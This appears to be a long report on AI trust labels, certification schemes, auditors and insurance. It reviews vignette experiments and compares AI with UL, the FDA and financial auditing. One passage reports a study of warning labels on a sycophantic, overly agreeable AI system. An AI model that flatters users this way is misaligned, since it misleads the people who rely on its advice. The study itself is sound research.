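Most of the experiments use vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary situations. Participants read about an AI system, with or without a label, and rate how much they would trust it. Vignettes are cheap to run and let researchers change the label while keeping everything else the same. But the system does not exist, so it has no real quality for participants to judge.

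### Labels that raised trust

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested an existing label, the Digital Trust Label. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, awards it to digital services that pass an audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

The researchers surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and sex. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated both from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated the same two systems again as if they carried it:

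| Rating | Before the label | With the label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 |

The label closed only about half of the gap in trust between high-stakes and low-stakes uses. This may overstate the label's effect, because the study had no comparison group that rated the systems twice without a label. Between the two ratings, the researchers also asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, so many could have guessed the study's purpose and raised their second ratings to match their answers.

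In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by showing the label to only some people, chosen at random. They measured two kinds of trust on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust is the belief that a system is competent, and affective trust is the belief that it is well-meaning and honest.

The experiment began with 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages. Participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a system that would decide whether to invite them to an interview. The certification label raised cognitive trust by 0.95 points and affective trust by 0.84.

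A follow-up with 232 people added a more detailed label, which listed a European Commission expert group's seven principles of trustworthy AI. The detailed label raised cognitive trust by 2.63 points, compared with 2.06 for the simple label. This suggests that people respond to what a label says as well as to whether there is one. But the simple label's effect on cognitive trust was more than twice as large as in the earlier study, even though the label, scenario and recruitment method were the same. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain in these two samples.

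The largest of the three experiments is a better guide. It tested the detailed label on 846 people, nearly all in the UK, recruited to resemble the country's population. Some participants read about high-stakes systems for hiring and university admissions, and others about low-stakes systems that recommend music and television series. In the low-stakes group, the label raised cognitive trust by 0.77 points and affective trust by 0.99. The effects in the high-stakes group did not differ significantly from these.

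The label also raised people's average intention to use the system from 3.40 to 4.04, or from mild reluctance to roughly the scale's neutral point of 4.

The researchers told the comparison group in this experiment that some AI systems had earned a label and that this one "has not received a certification label", so that both groups would know such labels existed. But ordinary uncertified products carry no such notice, and some participants may have thought the system had failed a test. The measured effect could therefore combine trust gained from the label with trust lost because of the notice. The notice is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the effect was about as large in the 128-person experiment, where the comparison group apparently got no notice.

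### What happened to systems without a label

Each of the 846 participants then rated a second system, which the researchers always described as uncertified. People who had just seen a labelled system gave the second one an average of 3.92 for cognitive trust, compared with 4.21 among people who had first seen another uncertified system. Intention to use was also lower after a labelled system, at 3.03 compared with 3.32. The difference in affective trust was too small to distinguish from chance.

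If the same thing happened in a real market, a small developer that could not afford certification might lose customers to certified rivals even if its product was just as good. Customers would be right to switch only if uncertified products were usually worse. That is less likely if certification is slow or expensive, because many good products would lack a label.

### Labels that made little difference

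*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems, but trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. That makes sense, since a seal gives people a reason to trust a system only if they trust its issuer. But people who trust institutions may differ from others in many ways, so this result does not prove that the same seal would increase trust if it came from a more trusted issuer.

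Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, compared an ordinary certificate with a much stronger assurance, formal verification. This is a mathematical proof that software has a certain property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. For example, a proof could guarantee that a robo-adviser, a program that invests people's money, never recommends a risky portfolio to a customer who wants to avoid risk.

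The researchers asked 520 people in an online panel based in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000. Each participant got one of four advisers and decided how much to hand over to it. Three of the advisers were AIs. One came with no information about its quality, another had a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation known for inspecting cars, and the third was formally verified. The fourth adviser was human.

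| Adviser | Average trust (1–5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The three AI advisers did not differ significantly in either trust or the amount invested. A rough calculation from the reported averages puts the certificate's effect on trust between −0.3 and +0.1 on the five-point scale, so any benefit was probably too small to be useful. The same calculation puts its effect on the average investment between about €5,000 less and €10,000 more. The certificate could therefore have had a worthwhile effect on investment that the experiment was too small to detect.

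Compared with people who had no information about quality, people who got the formally verified adviser felt that they understood their adviser better but did not trust it more.

The researchers then told participants that five years had passed and that the adviser had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year. At those rates, €60,000 would have grown to about €97,000 or shrunk to about €52,000. This news affected trust far more than the certificate or the proof had. But the vignette attributed the result partly to the market, so participants may have rewarded or blamed the adviser for luck.

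### Why the results disagree

The experiments differed in several ways that could explain their results:

| Experiment | Comparison | What participants learned about the label | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | The same people before they saw the label | The service met criteria in four areas | Up 7–9 points out of 100 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, 128 people | People who saw no label | The system met criteria for trustworthy AI | Up 0.8–1.0 on a seven-point scale |
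| De Almeida and colleagues, 846 people | People told that the system was uncertified | The same | Up 0.8–1.0 on a seven-point scale |
| Tausch and colleagues | People with no information about quality | TÜV had checked the system, but this did not ensure that it worked correctly | No significant change |

One proposed explanation, from Martin Adam and colleagues in 2020, is that labels increase trust in a product only when that trust is below a certain threshold. The smaller increases for low-stakes AI in the Swiss survey fit this idea, since people trusted those systems more to begin with.

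The other results fit it badly. Without a label, trust in the robo-adviser was 54% of the way up its scale. The 846 participants' cognitive trust in uncertified systems was also about 54% of the way up its scale, yet of these two groups, only the 846 responded to a label. The two scales used different questions, so the comparison is rough. But people in the Swiss survey trusted low-stakes AI even more at the start, and the label still raised their ratings.

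Differences in measurement do not explain much either, because Tausch and colleagues found no significant effect on stated trust or on the amount people would invest. Nationality does not seem to be the reason, since most participants in the two smaller experiments by de Almeida and colleagues also lived in Germany.

People do not seem to need to know the issuer for a label to have an effect, although the findings of Wischnewski and colleagues suggest that the issuer's identity might matter. TÜV is a household name in Germany, but its certificate had no significant effect. De Almeida and colleagues got large effects in Britain from a label that they attributed only to "a foundation specialized in assessing AI trustworthiness". When people do know the issuer, they may still need to trust it.

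The most plausible explanation is that the researchers described the label differently. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a labelled system met the criteria to be considered trustworthy, then asked whether they trusted it. Tausch and colleagues told participants that TÜV had tested the robo-adviser and that it followed appropriate processes, but warned that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". No experiment has yet varied only this wording, so the explanation is still a guess.

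If it is right, honest labels will have less effect than these positive results suggest. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a firm manages AI, not whether its chatbot is accurate. A label that explained this clearly would resemble the one on the robo-adviser. Leaving out the explanation might raise trust more, but only by letting people wrongly believe that the certificate covers accuracy.

### Graded labels and warnings

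A pass-or-fail label can mark only good products, because a product without one may have failed or never applied. A graded label can lower trust as well as raise it.

In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2025), Pfeuffer showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with labels for data security and privacy. The labels gave one of three grades, either as text or as a graphic. People trusted products with higher grades more and were willing to pay more for them. Text labels produced higher trust overall, but people were willing to pay a larger premium for a better grade when the label was a graphic.

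In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) made the setting more realistic by adding product pictures, invented brands and, in some cases, advertising slogans. The 100 participants each rated 16 products. A traffic light showed whether each product met the seven European principles to a low, intermediate or high degree. Trust, acceptance and intention to use rose with the grade. The slogans had no effect, and a bad grade for a product did not lower people's opinion of its brand. A company could therefore sell a badly rated product without much damage to its reputation, although people saw each combination of brand and grade only once.

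In both experiments, people rated products without a label about the same as products with the middle grade. This is too generous if the label is voluntary, because sellers with bad grades have the most reason to hide them. De Almeida and colleagues, by contrast, found that people trusted uncertified systems less. The explicit notice in the British experiment may have contributed to that drop, since Pfeuffer only left the label off.

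In the 2026 experiment, grades also had a stronger effect on people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly. If this holds in larger samples, labels may have the least effect on the people who most need help. A compulsory scheme would at least make poor grades visible to everyone.

Warnings can change people's opinion of an AI system without reducing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic, or overly agreeable, AI. One group saw no label, another saw a notice that the system was an AI, and two groups saw warnings about sycophancy.

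The plain AI notice made no detectable difference. The sycophancy warnings slightly lowered trust in the system's morality, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and made people slightly less willing to use it again. But they had only a limited effect on how much its advice swayed people, so measuring trust alone would have made the warnings look more useful than they were.

### Which certifiers people accept

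When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award an AI label, 49% of participants named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. Interviewees in a separate group of 12 said that auditors should have no financial ties to the firms they check. Participants in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), another interview study, also liked the idea of a central body, though one suggested leaving certification to users.

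Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, tested these preferences with 404 people in the UK. They chose the UK partly because trust in government was low there, making it a hard test for a government certifier. Each participant considered one type of certifier for eight uses of AI, including medical scans, policing and insurance prices. All of them learned that the certifier would apply the same international standards.

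| Certifier | Average approval (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

Participants approved of certification by the government significantly more than commercial certification or self-certification, but not significantly more than certification by a non-governmental organisation. They preferred government certification to commercial certification and self-certification in health and safety, but not in finance or in social uses such as housing.

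People approved of a company certifying itself about as much as an outside business doing it. They may not understand the difference, or they may doubt that a for-profit certifier is independent, which would be reasonable because certifiers often depend on fees from the firms they check. But public approval is a poor test of a certifier's competence. The government-run Energy Star programme, for example, approved a petrol-powered alarm clock.

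Older surveys found less trust in government. Blösser and Weihrauch cite a 2019 survey of 2,000 people in which government was the least trusted developer of AI. They also cite a 2021 survey of 6,054 people in five countries, who trusted universities most to develop and govern AI and trusted governments and commercial organisations least. People can reasonably want a government to inspect AI but not to build it. The British experiment did not include universities as a certifier, so it cannot show whether people would have preferred them.

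### What people say would make them trust AI

In the Swiss survey, 81% of respondents said they would prefer an AI system with a label, and 71% said they would be more likely to accept its decisions. But only 55% thought the label addressed their concerns about AI, and average trust rose by less than 10 points out of 100.

The gap between how much people say certification matters and how much it changes their trust is wider in finance. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification or professional titles very important when choosing a financial adviser. But their own participants trusted a certified robo-adviser no more than an uncertified one. Participants in the study by Wischnewski and colleagues wanted formal verification more than any other assurance, although they understood it least. Formal verification did not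 increase trust when Tausch and colleagues offered it.

One reason may be that a survey question about certification draws attention to it and has no consequences for the person answering. Someone choosing an adviser also has to think about risk, returns and their own needs. Surveys are still useful for finding out what people want a label to cover. In the Swiss interviews, people mainly worried about what happened to their data, and they thought the label dealt with this well. They also wanted to know how often the AI was right, which the label did not show. Some feared that a label without accuracy figures could encourage "blind trust".

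In the interviews, 11 of the 12 people understood "security" as the label's designers intended, but only two understood "fair user interaction" that way. A certifier could therefore apply that criterion correctly and still mislead most of the people who read the label.

### Whether trust follows quality

None of these vignette experiments can show whether labels produce calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with how trustworthy a product is. Pfeuffer randomly assigned grades to imaginary products, and participants' trust followed the grades. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the grade, but it also means that people trusted grades that were not based on any evidence about the products. A misleading seal such as TRUSTe's could have produced the same result.

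In the earlier example of two certifiers, a label from the strict one meant an 82% chance that a product was good, and a label from the lax one meant a 56% chance. If both labels raise trust by the same amount, they will look equally successful in a vignette experiment. To distinguish between the labels, researchers would need to have certifiers of known strictness label good and bad AI systems, let people use those systems, and record how often people relied on each one. Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment close to this in a simulated market, where people who saw accuracy scores tended to avoid bad systems, but those scores were always true.

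Vignettes also measure only first impressions. According to a research summary published by OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, trust in an unreliable system falls more sharply if the system is certified, because certification led people to expect more. A vendor's second-hand account is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the strong reaction to gains and losses in the robo-adviser experiment.

Experience can correct the impression a misleading label gives only if users find out how well the product worked. An investor can see a loss on a bank statement, but a job applicant rejected by software does not learn whether it judged them fairly, and someone who follows bad medical advice may never connect it with a later illness. A label's influence could last longest for products like these last two, known as credence goods, because users struggle to judge their quality even after using them.

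## The argument that these mechanisms transfer to AI, premise by premise

People who want outside checks on AI often argue from history. Rune Kvist co-founded AIUC, a start-up that sets standards for AI agents and insures them. In a typical version of the argument, he told Fortune (2025) that house fires led Benjamin Franklin to found a fire insurance company, that the insurance industry produced Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical appliances, and that car insurers developed crash tests. AIUC is betting that AI will follow the same path.

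A mechanism transfers if it has the effect on AI products that it has had on other products. The argument that it will do so needs five premises:

1. The product stays the same long enough for a verdict on it to remain true.
2. It has few enough uses for someone to test them.
3. People can notice harm and trace it to the product.
4. Outsiders can get the access and skill to judge the product.
5. Someone with power, such as a buyer, insurer, court or regulator, acts on the verdict.

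A complaint system can work without the first two premises, because users report whatever harmed them, but it fails without the third. Certification depends heavily on the first two, and every mechanism needs the fifth.

Three studies have compared AI with older industries. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) spoke to experts in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and cybersecurity for *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public which industries to learn from before publishing its *AI Accountability Policy Report* in March 2024. In *Going pro?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who audit or test AI, write standards or train auditors.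 The studies collected informed opinions and did not measure whether any mechanism had made AI products better.

### Products that change after a test

A crash-test result stays valid as long as the carmaker builds the same car. An AI developer can replace a model overnight without customers noticing, and an update can improve some answers while making others worse.

Suppose a certifier asks a model 1,000 questions about medicines and the model gets 10 wrong. The developer's next update corrects eight of those errors but introduces 20 new ones on the other questions. A certifier that rechecked only the original 10 would find two errors and conclude that the model had improved, while one that repeated all 1,000 questions would find 22.

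CDEI found the same difficulty in cybersecurity, where products consist of many software components that keep changing. More detailed certificates give buyers more information but tend to go out of date sooner.

The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a think tank, argues that the FDA designed its approval process for devices that do not change, so the process conflicts with software that keeps learning. A 2022 law partly solves this by letting device makers submit a plan that lists the changes they expect to make and the tests each new version must pass. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can release updates that fit it without applying again. For example, a company might retrain its scan-reading software on images from new scanners and release the update only if it still finds 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans. But this works best for software with one job,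 because the company can say in advance what an acceptable update would do.

Any such system also depends on the maker disclosing its changes, even in aviation, which has some of the strictest certification rules of any industry. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing increased how far a piece of flight-control software could move the aircraft's tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A safety assessment it had given the US aviation regulator still used the lower figure, so the regulator assessed something different from what Boeing built. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

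### One certificate in January, March and May

UL Solutions, which grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, launched its AI safety certification in November 2025. Its contracts cover what happens to a certificate when a product changes.

Suppose UL certifies a model that answers questions about medicines in January. The developer updates the model in March, and in May another company builds the new version into an app for pregnant women. The developer also holds a certificate from UL for its management system, the procedures it uses to run its AI work. The table applies UL Solutions' *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026) to the model and UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) to the developer:

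| Date | Certificate for the model | Certificate for the developer's management system |
|---|---|---|
| January | The January version met UL's requirements | The developer's procedures met ISO/IEC 42001 |
| March, if the developer tells UL about the update | Valid if UL accepts the change, perhaps after more tests | Valid if UL accepts the change |
| March, if the developer does not tell UL | Invalid | Invalid if the change could affect compliance |
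| May | Does not cover the app | Covers neither the model nor the app |

The model's certificate normally lasts three years, with a check every year. If the developer hides the March update, the certificate becomes invalid almost three years early, but a buyer who sees the certificate in April may have no way of knowing.

UL excludes the app in May because UL's terms do not extend to a separate product that incorporates the certified one. This is sensible because UL's January tests may have included few questions about pregnancy. But the app's maker could truthfully advertise that the app uses a certified model, and many customers would probably assume the certificate covered the app.

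Shorter certificates reduce the problem. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says that certificates under AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, last 12 months and require new technical tests at least every three months. Fin sells AI customer-service agents, so it has an interest in the scheme's reputation. If tests took place in mid-January and mid-April, a faulty update released on 1 March could still be in use for about six weeks before the next test.

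Certificates under the EU AI Act last up to five years for AI in products such as medical devices, and up to four years for other high-risk uses. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk product normally becomes responsible for that product's compliance. If the app in the example were high-risk, its maker could not rely on the January certificate alone and would have to show that the app complied.

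NTIA suggests that the US government keep a register of audits of AI systems. If the register listed the version, date and intended use that each audit covered, a buyer could see when a certificate was for a different version or use.

### Too many uses to test

The app for pregnant women has one purpose, whereas someone might use a general assistant to check a contract, plan a diet and write software, all within an hour. Groves and colleagues point out that it is hard to decide what an auditor should check in a model with so many uses. The model may also answer the same question differently each time, and a small change in spelling can alter the answer. One interviewee said that about 80% of the methods for evaluating agents did not overlap with those for existing generative models.

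Testing a model for even one use takes many questions. If it answers *n* randomly chosen questions without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 correct answers, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean up to 3,000 wrong answers a day if people ask a million such questions daily. Software can run far more than 1,000 tests, but someone has to know the right answers, and the test questions have to resemble the ones people ask.

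A certifier can avoid much of this by assessing a specific use instead of a model. UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* describes an evaluation that begins by defining the product's intended use. UL intends it to supplement existing standards for particular kinds of product. In March 2026, UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates, for an agent that helps manage a data centre's energy and a platform that runs buildings. Operators of data centres and buildings can list most of what such systems will have to do.

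Chemical regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency approves a pesticide for particular crops, and a farmer who sprays it on another crop breaks the law. Under EU rules, companies that make hazardous chemicals in large quantities have to explain how to handle them safely in each use they know about. A customer with a new use generally has to either ask the supplier to cover it or assess the risk itself. The maker doesn't have to foresee every use, because a company that finds a new one takes on some of the responsibility.

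The rule for chemicals would suit the company that built the app in May, since it chose the new use and could test it. The rule works badly for a general chatbot because the person who finds a new use may be a worried parent who can't assess the risk. The developer could block every untested use, but the chatbot would then lose much of its value.

Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted separate standards for different fields, and one suggested starting with templates for common uses. Hiring is a good place to start because people already understand the main concerns. But choosing a narrow use is not enough. New York City's law covers hiring, and its audits measure bias but not whether a tool picks good employees.

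### Harm that leaves no trace

Harm from AI is often hard to notice or trace, as the bromide poisoning and New York's hiring law showed. In some ways, though, AI should be easier to investigate than older products. A company can store every question and answer, which is a more complete record of use than exists for a product like a kettle. AI errors also repeat, and thousands of identical faults are easier to connect than thousands of different human mistakes. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could approve thousands of defective units before anyone noticed.

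UL's terms require the developer of a certified product to record complaints, show them to UL on request and tell UL promptly if it learns that the product could be a substantial hazard. But these duties do not help if users never complain.

Medical researchers have found ways to detect harm that no individual could trace. Vioxx, a painkiller that US regulators approved in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks, but heart attacks are so common that a doctor could not tell whether the drug had caused a particular one. In 2004, a trial that randomly gave patients Vioxx or a dummy pill found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among those on the drug, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it.

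AI developers could run similar comparisons by giving different versions of a model to randomly chosen users, but they would need to know what happened to those users afterwards. A developer can count how many people end a conversation early, but not how many go to hospital a month later, unless users share their medical records. The third premise therefore holds for a defective production line or a failed payment, but without such data it often does not hold for bad advice.

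### Finding qualified judges

An outsider needs both access and skill to judge an AI product. Developers decide how much evaluators such as METR can see and publish, but lawmakers could change that by requiring access. Skill takes longer to build. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) reported that NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, thought a well-functioning audit system for AI could take years, partly because it would need a workforce of independent auditors.

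The people Groves and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that AI auditors need technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, and that a team is more likely to have all three than one person. They disagreed on which activities count as checking an AI system. Many thought certifying auditors would be useful, and many suggested their own organisation as the best one to do it.

Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies sell such checks in the UK, about 80 of them specialists. But buyers struggle to tell good companies from bad ones, which is Akerlof's lemons problem again. One interviewee said some auditors' certificates "just look nice" and others imply real ability, "but it's hard to know which".

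Vague standards make auditors harder to compare. Another interviewee said a company could meet parts of ISO/IEC 42001 with either very little work or an enormous amount.

Financial auditing is the closest precedent for solving this. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) describes the US system. A private body writes accounting rules, and independent auditors check companies' accounts. A board that Congress created in 2002 inspects the auditors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees both the board and the body that writes the rules. NTIA considers this system relatively effective and lists proposals to copy parts of it, such as an oversight board for AI auditors and yearly audits of how companies control AI risks.

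Congress created this system only in response to disasters, introducing the original requirements after the 1929 stock market crash and adding the board after Enron and other companies collapsed. Financial auditors also have detailed rules for what counts as revenue or debt, while AI auditors have no comparable rules for what counts as safe.

CDEI found that certification was consistently one of the last parts of a safety system to mature, after principles, standards and methods of testing. When it published its lessons in 2023, ISO/IEC 42001 was still awaiting approval. That standard and Europe's EN 18286 have since come out, but both cover how a company works, so auditors still lack agreed limits for most products. CDEI wanted auditors, developers and users to start planning early rather than wait for every standard. It also warned of a "race to the bottom" among certifiers, and wanted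 schemes to be able to remove bad certifiers without making it too hard for new ones to enter.

### Insurers and the first electrical laboratory

A qualified judge achieves little if nobody acts on the verdict. Underwriters Laboratories succeeded partly because its first backers had money at risk.

In 1893 William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected wiring at the World's Fair in Chicago. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* notes that many of the installations were new and unproven, and that the fair ran without a major electrical fire. *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, an encyclopedia entry, says that people worried about unexplained fires turned to Merrill to find out whether electricity was the cause. He set up a laboratory above a fire insurance patrol station with $350 of equipment and money from two insurers' associations. The laboratory issued its first test report in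 March 1894.

Insurers had reason to want accurate tests, because they had to pay if a laboratory approved a dangerous device and a building burned down. They could also charge more to insure a building with untested equipment, or refuse to insure it. This gave manufacturers a reason to have their equipment tested even if their customers knew nothing about electricity.

Merrill added a label for safety products in 1906. According to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*, more than six million fire extinguishers carried the mark by 1923. That figure is evidence of demand for the label, but it doesn't measure how many fires the label prevented. Regulators later relied on the laboratory too. OSHA's *Certificate of Recognition* lists UL among the laboratories whose tests the US workplace-safety regulator accepts.

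The incentives behind UL's AI certificates are weaker. The insurers who funded Merrill risked paying for the whole building, but the company that wants an AI certificate pays UL for it, and UL's terms limit its liability to the fees it received. If UL charged $50,000 to certify a product that then caused $10 million of damage, the developer could recover at most $50,000 from UL. UL would still risk the reputation it has built over more than 130 years.

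### Whether anyone demands certified AI

For CDEI's *Industry temperature check* (2022), the British government asked companies about outside checks on AI. Participants strongly believed that such checks could give a company a competitive edge, yet those in recruitment and automated vehicles ranked lack of demand among their most serious barriers. Recruitment firms often bought AI tools assuming the supplier had already checked them.

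The public may make the same assumption. Groves and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools had to be certified before going on sale. People who believe this have no reason to ask for certification.

Only two of the 15 people Groves and colleagues interviewed said companies lacked enough incentive to adopt such checks without regulation and liability, but their view fits other evidence the researchers cite that demand for outside checks has lagged behind supply. Most interviewees doubted that regulation would drive the industry, because governments were moving towards deregulation. Some hoped that business customers would demand checks to reduce their own legal risk.

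One interviewee pointed to Volvo as proof that industry can lead. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, tested it thoroughly and let other carmakers use the design. But Britain did not require carmakers to fit seat belts until 1965, or drivers to wear them until 1983. A company can show that a safety measure works, but the example suggests it may take a law to make everyone use it.

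NTIA concluded that AI companies would face consequences only through regulation, market pressure or legal liability. NTIA's *Learning From Other Models* recommends making some checks compulsory, depending on the risk, rather than relying entirely on voluntary good practice. But NTIA's *Market Development* (2024) suggests that lawmakers could encourage companies to get certified by protecting those that do from some lawsuits, which carries the same risk for users as California's SB 813.

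### Insurers' response to AI

Insurers could provide the pressure that regulators have not, but so far many have tried to avoid AI risks. Ordinary business policies used to cover losses from AI because they didn't mention it. In January 2026, as Lyons describes, the organisation that drafts standard wording for most US general liability insurers introduced optional clauses that exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. Suppose an employee uses a chatbot to draft the instructions for a ladder, and a customer follows them and falls. The insurer could argue that the exclusion applies, even though the ladder itself doesn't use AI.

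Because AI faults repeat, they are easier to trace but harder to insure. Suppose an insurer charges 10,000 companies $1,300 each a year, and each company has a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling $10 million, and its $13 million in premiums will cover them in almost every year. If all the companies use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.

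Fire insurers faced a similar problem, because fires spread. The Great Chicago Fire of 1871 ruined dozens of them, but the industry survived and paid for Merrill's laboratory two decades later. Insurers could limit their losses from a shared AI fault by capping what they pay or by spreading their business across different models. But they have much less experience with AI losses than they had with fires, so they don't yet know what to charge.

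Insurance policies still vary in how they treat AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report that found that most insurers' policies do not address AI and that there is no clear standard. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Erin Kenneally said in an interview that insurers were excluding AI from their policies faster than they were adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so it stands to gain from their concern.

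Exclusions may still lead to a market for tested AI. Lyons notes that insurers began excluding hacking and data breaches from ordinary policies about 20 years ago, and a large market in separate cyber insurance followed. Companies that lose cover for AI have a reason to buy it separately, and the new insurer can ask for tests first.

A few insurers have started to offer such cover. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* describes a policy for the voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers use. The policy followed more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other tests. LRQA, an auditing company that works with AIUC, says certified companies must undergo thousands of these simulations every quarter. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the insurer Cowbell announced a policy in November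 2026 for US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf.

The ElevenLabs policy is the closest parallel to Merrill's laboratory, because a test helped a company get insurance. How well it discourages lenient testing depends on who pays the claims. AIUC will lose money on lenient tests if it bears much of the cost. If other insurers bear it instead, AIUC could earn more by certifying more companies, and those insurers would have to judge its tests for themselves. No published claims record yet shows whether certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones.

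These policies also leave out many of the people who most need protection, such as someone who asks a free chatbot about a lump. A business that uses a voice agent may have to satisfy an insurer before it can get cover, but the person asking about the lump has no insurer requiring anyone to test the chatbot.
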